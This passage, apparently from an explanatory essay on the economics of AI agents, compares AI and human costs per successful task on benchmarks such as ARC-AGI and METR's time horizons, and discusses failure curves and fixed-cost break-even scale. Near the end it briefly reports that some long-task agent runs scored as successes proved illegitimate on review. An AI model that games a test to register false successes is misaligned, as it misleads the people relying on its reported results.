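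Luo and colleagues also gave one agent, Kimi K3, four times as long. Its cost per attempt more than tripled, from $2.23 to $7.62, but it succeeded about three times as often, so its cost per successful task rose only slightly, from $11.88 to $12.62.

The AutoDataBench costs leave out the model that judged the tasks and the trial runs that tested their difficulty. *VADE* (2026), a system that turns finance and legal documents into test tasks for AI agents, gives an idea of how much computation such checking can require. Verification and repair used 34% of its tokens, compared with 28% for finding the tasks and screening them for difficulty. At least 76.7% of the tasks it delivered had needed repair. Replacing human reviewers with software can make checking much cheaper, but the cost of checking still has to be included in *k*.

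### Common mistakes

Neither the price per token nor the number of tokens is enough to work out the cost of a task. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra's token prices are 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ran Astra on coding tasks, each task cost $7.09, only about 15% more than with the earlier OpenAI model in the comparison. In Claw-Eval, DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much per run.

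Cost per attempt doesn't account for failures, so it stays the same when the success rate drops. The cheapest agent in AutoDataBench cost 50 cents per attempt but almost ten times that per usable task.

Savings on professional work often look enormous when a comparison leaves out the cost of checking. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) puts the average human charge at $24.79 a task and the agents' cost at $0.94 or $2.39, a reduction of more than 90%, but notes that people may still need to verify the work. If a check cost 24% of the human charge, as it did in GDPval, it would add about $6 and bring the agents' cost to roughly 30% of the human charge, before any repairs.

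Subscriptions can also hide the cost. TechSpot reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis used up the weekly limits on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans in a test. A $200 monthly ChatGPT plan allowed up to $14,000 of use at the prices developers pay per token, and a $200 Claude plan allowed about $8,000. Someone who divides the fee by the number of tasks could get a cost 40 to 70 times too low. One sign of this mistake is that the cost per task falls whenever the subscriber does more tasks that month. The subscription fee is the right number for a buyer deciding what to use this month, but a forecast should use the developer price because a provider can raise the fee or tighten the limits.

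Holding a model to a lower standard than a person makes the model look cheaper, even though its work hasn't changed. Other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing drafts in GDPval and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, 23% better than the human's work, and most of the rest usable but weaker. If a firm accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic drafts, GPT-5's success rate would rise from 39% to about 82%, and its one-try cost would fall from $307 to about $151. But if the weaker drafts are good enough for the job, the threshold should also fall to what the firm would pay a person for work of that standard.

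## Reading benchmark results together with their cost

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Most evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks. A score gives the success rate *p* but not *c*, the cost of an attempt. This omission became serious with reasoning models, because the same model can often score higher by working longer on each question. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, ARC Prize argued that testers comparing two systems now had to consider how much computing each one used as well as its answers.

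ARC Prize is a nonprofit that maintains ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks with unusually good cost records. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of small grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one, and that the solver gets two tries at each answer.

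### Plotting score against cost

A cost-aware leaderboard plots each system's score against its cost per task. One system *dominates* another if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The systems that no other system dominates make up the *Pareto frontier*.

The table compares five systems on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark, at the end of 2025. The GPT-5.2 figures come from *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, the Claude figures from ARC Prize and the Gemini figures from Chollet and colleagues.

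| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 | No |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29.00 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro with refinement software | 54% | $31 | $57.41 | No |

Systems can be compared at a fixed score by finding the cheapest one that reaches it. For a score of at least 50%, that is GPT-5.2 Thinking, at $1.90 a task. They can also be compared at a fixed budget by finding the highest score the money will buy, which at $1 a task is Gemini 3 Pro's 31%. Cost parity requires equal quality, so it has to be dated using a fixed score.

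ARC Prize's annual competition limits spending to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry a year later scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

A system on the frontier can still be a poor buy. Over 100 puzzles, GPT-5.2 Pro costs $1,382 more than GPT-5.2 Thinking and solves 1.3 more of them, so each extra solution costs about $1,060. Moving from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 Thinking costs about $5 per extra solution. The better system is worth its price only if a failure would cost the buyer more than an extra solution does. The difference in score between the two GPT-5.2 models may also be due to chance, because it amounts to one or two puzzles out of 120, and ARC Prize runs each test once rather than averaging several runs.

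The fourth column gives Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on this measure, although it fails more than two-thirds of the puzzles and may fail many of them no matter how many times it is run. The measure is most useful for comparing systems that already meet the required score.

### How cost reached the leaderboards

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued early for reporting cost. It compared elaborate coding agents with simple strategies, such as asking the same model again when its program failed a test. The simple strategies did about as well for much less money, and agents of similar accuracy differed in cost by almost a factor of 100. A developer who reported only accuracy could therefore rank higher on a leaderboard by calling the model more often. The same research group later created the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran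 many models and agents under common conditions and published the cost of each result.

In 2025, Erol and colleagues added a test for economic progress that requires a new model to produce correct answers more cheaply than both earlier models and a human expert.

ARC Prize reports what runs cost and also limits spending. Its testing policy caps each run on its verified leaderboard at $10,000, calculated from retail prices. The cap made a difference when OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). The larger run cost roughly $4,500 a puzzle. If cost rose in proportion to computing, the smaller run cost about $26 a puzzle, and each additional puzzle solved cost close to $38,000.

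### The price of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle

A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro beat o3's higher score at about 1/390 of the cost, and prices kept falling in 2026. The Opus 4.8 result below comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the DeepSeek result comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
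| December 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | about $4,500 | about $5,100 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.65 | $12.87 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | $1.47 | $1.84 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 | $7.47 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | $1.88 | $2.02 |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (medium effort) | 91.5% | $0.91 | $0.99 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | $0.02 | $0.02 |

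Matching o3's score cost roughly 200,000 times less after 19 months. That ratio depends on o3's cost of $4,500 per puzzle, which was an estimate for a preview rather than a price OpenAI charged. If the estimate was ten times too high or too low, the cost fell about 20,000-fold or 2,000,000-fold, respectively. The date when the AI became as cheap as a person would stay the same, since even $450 is far more than anyone pays a person to solve a puzzle.

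Scores of 95% or more are now common. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 98.5% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by November 2026, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The list omits costs, so it can't be used to confirm that such a score costs less than $1. The lowest price in the table at that level is $7.17, for Gemini 3 Deep Think. The current minimum is probably much lower, because a DeepSeek model reached 94.5% in September and its predecessor cost 2 cents a puzzle.

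### What a person costs

The usual figure for human cost, $5 a puzzle, includes only the bonus for solving it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that ARC Prize also paid participants $115 to $150 for attending. They attempted an average of 33 test grids each. If they solved 53% of these, about the highest plausible average given in the essay for the evaluation puzzles, attendance adds roughly $7 to $9 per solution, bringing the total to $12 to $14. People also cite a figure of about $17, which includes attendance.

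Both amounts come from ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people longer than those in ARC-AGI-1. A separate study of 1,729 online workers gives a closer comparison for ARC-AGI-1. Each worker received $10 for attempting five puzzles, plus $1 if they had solved one picked at random. They averaged 64% on the public evaluation set, so each solved puzzle cost about $3.33.

Calculating the human cost from wages gives an even lower figure. People took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which comes to $1.08 at $24 an hour. This excludes the time they spent on puzzles they failed.

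The next table lists each of these human costs with the date by which a model in the price history cost less per solved puzzle. Another system may have done so earlier.

| Required score | $13, with attendance | $5, bonus only | $3.33, online workers | $1.08, time at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | December 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025 | About June 2026 |
| 90% | December 2025 | Early 2026 | Early 2026 | About June 2026 |
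| 95% | Early 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

At 90%, GPT-5.2 Pro costs only slightly less than the $13 figure, but clearly less than $17. Using the lowest human cost instead of the highest lowers the threshold twelvefold but delays parity by only about six months, because the machine's price was falling so quickly. If the price had fallen 10% a year, the same difference in the threshold would move the date by more than two decades.

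The deployment threshold should reflect the cheapest adequate alternative, so $3.33 is probably the best of these figures for ARC-AGI-1. Someone who wanted thousands of puzzles solved would not pay people to travel to a test centre. The o3 preview cost around 1,500 times the $3.33 threshold when it first passed 85%, and models matched that threshold at the same score a little over a year later.

Comparisons with humans also depend on which human score is used. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1, but that was the score of one of two early testers, and online workers averaged much less. The leaderboard's 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle, but the average participant solved only about half. GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore matched the average participant on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, at $3.59 per solution, but fell far short of the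 panel's combined 100%. By July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash had scored 61.4% at 4 cents a puzzle. GPT-6.2 came close to the panel's score in November, with 95.8%.

### Games, and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the goal and the controls, and scores more for finishing in fewer moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 0.5%. A few months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That cost was nearly twice ARC Prize's cap.

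The test set has 55 games, so Astra cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize puts human pay at $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one completed. In the play records from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. If they did equally well on the test set, each completed game cost about $35 in human pay, and Astra cost roughly ten times as much.

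ARC Prize also prices the electricity a player's brain uses, at less than a tenth of a cent per game. That figure may be useful for comparing brains with chips, but an employer has to pay for the person's time.

Astra's result depended heavily on its *harness*. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness as the software that manages a model's context, tools, memory and recovery from errors. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations.

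| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapter scored higher and cost less at every effort level. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, so the saving did not come from solving easier games. Maximum effort was cheaper than none in both columns, probably because a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves.

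Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much Sol gained from retaining its reasoning and condensing conversations. The Decoder reports a score of 38.3% with those settings. Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings, provided testers clearly report both the settings and the cost.

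A harness can also raise the cost. The refinement software in the ARC-AGI-2 table, from the company Poetiq, repeatedly improved Gemini 3 Pro's answers, raising the score from 31% to 54% and multiplying the cost by 38. GPT-5.2 Thinking soon reached almost the same score without the software, at a sixteenth of the cost of Gemini 3 Pro with it.

The differences are larger still among outside developers. On the 25 public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* has one entry at 99.0% for $400, another at 100% for $2,986 and a third at 38.1% for $18,000. The cheapest of the three cost $16 a game, less than half the estimated human cost, and dates from July 2026, before Astra's release. AI may therefore have reached cost parity with humans on ARC-AGI-3 before the expensive official breakthrough. But the developers reported these results themselves, on games they could study in advance,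 and did not all use the same model, so the evidence for parity is much weaker than for ARC-AGI-1.

### What the prices leave out

ARC Prize uses retail prices because anyone can check them. A retail price may include a large profit, or a provider may sell below cost to win customers. As with subscriptions, the gap between price and cost matters more to a forecaster than to a buyer.

Some published costs are provisional estimates, which ARC Prize says it based on other models' prices or on incomplete tests. It also marks unfinished tasks as wrong, so a low score can reflect timeouts rather than wrong answers. When timeouts kept Opus 4.8 at maximum effort from finishing ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize excluded the result instead.

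Familiarity with the benchmark may also have raised models' scores. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues later found Gemini 3 Deep Think using ARC's standard colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. They conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents simple memorisation, but a model can still benefit from training on similar ones. Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much this helped.

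Familiarity with the puzzle format could lower costs as well as raise scores, because a model that recognises the format needs fewer tokens to work out the task. The price of solving an ARC puzzle may therefore have fallen faster than the price of unfamiliar reasoning in general, and we should not assume that the price of legal work or accounting has also fallen 200,000-fold.

ARC-AGI also checks every answer for free. Paying a person $24 an hour to spend one minute checking each of DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers would add 40 cents to the 2 cents the model costs per puzzle. Counting failed attempts, the cost per solved puzzle would rise from 2 cents to 47 cents.

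## Checking whether AI agents are becoming dearer relative to people

Solving an ARC puzzle has become extremely cheap, but a puzzle takes a person only a few minutes. AI agents now attempt software jobs that would take an engineer hours, and that requires far more computing. If the cost of agents grows faster than the length of the jobs they can do, each new record for job length will be less affordable than the last, and deployment will fall further behind capability. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in December 2025 that this was probably happening. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied in 2026 that it was not. Both used data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.

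### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% *time horizon*. An agent's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes successfully half the time. The agent may need only minutes for a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they estimated o3's at around 110 minutes. Growth has since sped up to about tenfold a year, from threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

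To find an agent's time horizon, METR times human experts on each task and runs the agent on it six times. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, so they are tidier than most paid work.

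METR aims to measure the best a model can do, so it gives each run enough tokens for the success rate to level off. Because it has no reason to stop at that point, it sometimes spends many times more than the result required. METR (2026) acknowledges that the time horizon does not fully specify a budget. The unspecified budget matters little if agents stop improving at a small fraction of human cost, but a lot if they are still improving when their cost approaches what an engineer would be paid.

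### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculated what an agent costs per hour of human work by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. If horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizons, agents become more expensive relative to people.

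Ord read the costs from a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost, such as a one-hour horizon for $10 and a two-hour horizon for $20, lie on the same diagonal line. For each model, Ord found the line with the lowest hourly cost that touched the model's curve and called the point of contact the "sweet spot". Past that point, an extra 10% of spending lengthens the horizon by less than 10%.

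Hourly costs at the sweet spots ranged from 40 cents, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But the models cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task an engineer would do for $180.

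Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and near their limits. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects spending that cannot keep growing, and practical use will fall further and further behind the trend.

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than the others. METR's page suggested that their prices were estimates based on o1, an older and expensive model, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. Any such error could affect the trend as well as the level, because o3 and GPT-5 are among the most capable models on the chart. Ord also had few models and did not plot hourly cost against release date. Ord later commented that the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

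### The reply

The critic used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each model, the critic selected solved tasks close in length to the model's 50% horizon, then divided the computing cost by what a person would have cost. The median ratio for recent leading models was about 3%, and it did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The critic also recalculated the horizons, counting a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. Horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/32 of the human cost. If rising spending had been driving the trend, horizons should have grown more slowly under the tight cap.

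The main objection to Ord's calculation is that it can overstate a model's hourly cost. Ord takes the spending limit per task that a model needs to reach a given horizon and divides it by the length of that horizon. But METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks also raise the 50% horizon. Suppose a model solves two-hour tasks for $2 and a few eight-hour tasks for $20. The eight-hour successes count only if the limit is at least $20. If counting them raises the horizon to three hours, dividing $20 by three gives $6.67 an hour, although the model never spent more than $2.50 an hour on any task it solved.

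In METR's records, GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29. By Ord's method, reaching a horizon in that range requires a limit of more than $10. The critic estimates that dividing the limit by the horizon overstates the typical hourly cost by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it is hard to draw a trend from the results.

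The objection is sound, and the chart has another problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in an exchange with Ord that METR drew the curves by cutting runs off early. GPT-5 often left part of its work until its budget had almost run out, so it looked worse at low budgets than it would have if METR had told it to work cheaply. Ord agreed that the curves do not show the best performance available for each budget. A separate note, METR (2026), also distinguishes stopping one run at different points from running an agent several times with different budgets.

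### What the 3% leaves out

The critic's 3% is the cost of a typical success, but a buyer also pays for failures. At the 50% horizon there is one failure for every success, so the cost ratio is 6% if a failure costs the same as a success and 33% if it costs ten times as much. A failure would have to cost about 32 times as much as a success for the ratio to reach 100%. When the critic included failed runs, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, and hardly changed for most other models. Ord's worry may therefore have been more accurate for OpenAI's first reasoning models than for later ones.

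Including only successes probably also skews the sample toward tasks that are cheap for the model, even among tasks of the same length. We can't infer from the solved tasks what the unsolved ones would cost.

The critic also had to estimate the cost of each run, because METR's records give only the total number of tokens. The critic assumed that half were input (text the model reads) and half were output. Since agents resend their history with each request, input probably makes up most of the total. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, an even split costs $9 per million tokens, while a run with 90% input costs $4.20 per million. Assuming an even split therefore probably makes agents look too expensive.

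The human cost estimates contain errors as well. METR mostly takes its human times from successful attempts, so the human cost also leaves out failures. But METR says its times are probably too long for experts doing familiar work, because the people it hired started with little context.

The largest omission is the cost of checking. METR scores its tasks by computer, but most firms would need a person to check the work. If an attempt costs 3% of the human price, a check costs 24% (as in GDPval) and half the attempts succeed, then making one attempt, checking it and having a human redo the failures costs an average of 77% of the human price. That saves 23%, rather than the 97% saved if checking and failures are ignored.

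If checking an agent's work always takes the same share of the time a person would need to do the task, checking does not make agents more expensive relative to people as tasks get longer. But mistakes may be harder to find in a week's work than in an hour's, which could raise that share. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes turned out on review to be illegitimate.

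### The hardest task and the same task

Ord's figures and the critic's also measure different things. Suppose last year's best model did one-hour tasks for $12 and could do nothing longer, while this year's does one-hour tasks for $3 and eight-hour tasks for $480. The hourly cost of the longest task a model can do has risen from $12 to $60, even though the one-hour task now costs a quarter as much. If engineers cost $120 an hour, the model already does the eight-hour task for half what an engineer would cost. Deployment is delayed only if a model still costs more than a person when it first becomes able to do a task.

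Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, gives two reasons why spending on agents may grow. Agents may be doing bigger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be using more computing relative to the human cost of the same job. Only the second brings agents closer to being uneconomic. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but illustrated the argument with invented data. Ord replied that a new model could be cheaper at every task length and still have a more expensive sweet spot, as in the example above.

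Greenblatt's distinction suggests testing whether newer models do better at the same fraction of human cost, and the critic's capped horizons show that they do. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly reports that models trained with more compute score higher at any given level of spending on inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to a related argument by Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls fast.

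In July 2026 METR published a comparison of agents and people on the same budgets in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, an uncertain figure based largely on interviews with two contributors.

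GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvement that held up when METR retested it, but the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. On this problem, newer agents became better value relative to people, but they still stopped making progress at budgets where people continued to improve. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the cost.

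For software tasks of up to a few hours, computing costs give little reason to expect deployment to fall further behind METR's trend. There is much less evidence for longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even its expanded task set as nearly saturated, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

### How failures raise the cost of long tasks

An agent that can do an hour's work might seem able to do eight hours' work by carrying on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason why it often can't. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the whole task, and the risk is the same for every minute of human work. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

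*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon. Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life, because the success rate halves each time the task grows by that amount. An agent with a two-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to keep to tasks about a seventieth as long as its half-life, or less than two minutes.

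The effect on cost follows from dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. Let *a* be the agent's computing cost per hour of human work, and *w* the hourly wage. An attempt costs *a* × *t*, so a success costs *a* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*), while a person costs *w* × *t*. The cost ratio is therefore

(*a* / *w*) × 2^(*t*/*h*)

A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, but the agent's cost relative to a person's doubles each time the task gets longer by one half-life. Stopping failed runs at their first mistake would save money, but the agent's cost would still grow exponentially with task length.

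Setting the ratio to 1 gives the longest task worth giving to the agent:

*t* = *h* × log₂(*w* / *a*)

If an attempt costs 3% of the human price, the longest affordable task is about five half-lives long. Halving the price of computing adds only one half-life to that length, whereas doubling the half-life doubles it, so cheaper tokens are a poor substitute for reliability on long jobs.

Ord's curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports Ord's curve in a different setting. Steady proportional decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until a certain length and then collapsed, or followed a similar threshold pattern.

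But the risk may fall as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has survived the early steps has understood the job. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes a later analysis by Hamilton that used a Weibull curve,

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

This curve is Ord's model when *κ* is 1, and a smaller *κ* makes success fall more slowly on tasks longer than the horizon. Hamilton estimated *κ* at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. The cost ratio under this curve is (*a*/*w*) × 2^((*t*/*h*)^*κ*). When *κ* is below 1, the ratio rises more slowly on long tasks than in Ord's model, but it still eventually exceeds any fixed saving.

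METR's own curve, *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), is gentler still. *β* is about 1 for a model whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When *β* is about 1, the cost ratio rises roughly in proportion to task length instead of exponentially.

The next table gives the longest affordable task under each curve, as a multiple of the 50% horizon. Each attempt costs 3% of the human price, and every retry has the same chance of success.

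| Failure curve | Checking is free | Checking costs 24% of the human price |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.7 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| METR's curve, *β* = 1 | 32.3 | 2.7 |

When checking is free, the longest affordable task is six times longer under the gentlest curve than under the steepest. The gap is much smaller if a person checks every attempt, because repeated checks soon cost more than doing the work.

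Retries are also less useful than the table assumes, as in Claw-Eval. Zhao proves that mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a gentle curve even if the risk within each task is constant, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote. If an agent succeeds on one task 90% of the time and on another 10% of the time, retrying each until it works takes an average of 5.6 attempts per task, because the hard one needs ten on average. An estimate based on the average success rate of 50% would be only two.

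METR's data contain a lot of this variation. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, a second try after a failure would work only about one time in six. A second try is still worth paying for when a computer can check the result for free. But when a check costs 24% of the human price, an attempt needs a 27% chance of success to pay for itself, so it is cheaper for the engineer to take over after the first failure.

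## Adding fixed costs and finding the scale a system needs

The costs counted so far, such as computing and checking, grow with the number of tasks. Adapting a system to a firm's work and maintaining it add fixed costs, so the average cost of a task also depends on how many tasks the system does.

Let *F* be the fixed cost per year, *c* the machine's running cost per successful task, and *H* the human cost of the same task. A system that does *N* tasks a year has an average cost per task of

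*c* + *F* / *N*

This equals the human cost when

*N* = *F* / (*H* − *c*)

which is the system's *minimum viable scale*, the volume of work over which its fixed costs must be spread before it is cheaper than labour.

The invoice software costs $2 per good entry and the clerk costs $3, so each entry saves $1. If adapting and maintaining the software costs $20,000 a year, the office needs 20,000 invoices a year to break even. Cutting the running cost to $1 per entry would halve that number, but even software that ran for free would need about 6,700 invoices. The break-even number would fall further only if the fixed cost were smaller or the clerk cost more per entry.

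### The mechanical reaper

Economic historians have argued for decades about minimum scale for the reaper, a machine that cuts grain. Two American inventors patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers did not buy many until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation, according to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016), is that the Crimean War limited Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat.

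In 1966 the economist Paul David offered another explanation, which was that most farms had been too small. A reaper could cut about 110 acres in a season, but a farmer with 20 acres still had to buy a whole one. The smallest farm on which it paid was therefore

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / harvest wages saved per acre

Suppose a reaper costs $30 a year and saves 75 cents an acre. It pays on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. If wages rise until it saves $1 an acre, the threshold falls to 30 acres. David argued that this happened in the Midwest, where railway builders competed with farms for workers. He estimated that the threshold was 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage in 1849–53, but only five acres above it in the next four years. Farms were also growing, but David gave more weight to the falling threshold.

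Alan Olmstead, another economist, objected in the 1970s that farmers often shared reapers. The threshold applies to all the grain one machine cuts, whoever owns the land, so two neighbours with 20 acres each could reach a 40-acre threshold together. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) showed that surprisingly many small farmers were among the early buyers, and that local markets for reaping services helped the machine spread.

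The more sharing costs to arrange, the less it lowers the threshold. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, points out that farm size would not matter if sharing cost nothing to arrange, while a prohibitive cost would leave David's threshold unchanged. Pomfret found no evidence of sharing in Ontario, but conceded that the case against it was far from proven.

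Olmstead also criticised David for treating the reaper of the 1830s as a finished product, when it was heavy and unreliable. Pomfret's results support this criticism. David had compared the threshold only with the average farm size, but Pomfret used the full range of farm sizes in Ontario and found that improvements in design contributed most to the reaper's spread. Farm size came second, ahead of wages and machine prices. Some of the delay that seems to be due to scale was therefore due to the shortcomings of the early machines.

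### Pricing a vision system

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues applied the idea of minimum viable scale to computer vision across the US economy. The 23% that Acemoglu used comes from this paper. They searched the O\*NET database for tasks in which software could interpret images in place of a person, such as checking products at the end of an assembly line. They excluded tasks such as driving, which need much more than vision, and were left with 414 tasks in non-farm businesses.

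For each task, Svanberg and colleagues asked people who knew the work for the highest error rate a qualified worker could have. They averaged about nine answers per task, and the typical requirement was 92% accuracy. A machine had to match the required accuracy, which made the two costs comparable. The respondents were recruited online, and Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that some may have had only a vague idea of how many mistakes are acceptable.

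The next step was to add up what each system would cost over a life of five years. Money due later counts for less, because the firm can invest it in the meantime, so the study converts every payment to its value today:

cost = *B* + *D* + *T* + the sum, for *t* = 0 to 4, of [(*M* + *D*′) / 1.05^*t* + (*R* + *T*′) / (1.05 × 1.22)^*t*]

*B* is the cost of building the system, *D* the cost of the example images it learns from, and *T* the cost of the computing used to train it. *M* is the yearly maintenance cost and *R* the yearly running cost. *D*′ and *T*′ are the yearly costs of data and computing for retraining the system, since its accuracy falls as conditions change. The 1.05 applies a 5% discount rate, and the 1.22 allows for computing getting cheaper. A firm automates the task if this total is less than five years of pay and benefits for the time its workers spend on the task, discounted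 in the same way.

Computing costs hardly matter in this calculation. The study uses an upper limit of 40 cents of computing for each hour of human work replaced, or $800 a year for a full-time job. Building the system costs far more, an estimated $1,765,000. That estimate comes from a single IBM project, which forecast demand and did not involve images. It covers six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each for six months, along with some of the client's own staff. Maintenance adds $242,840 a year.

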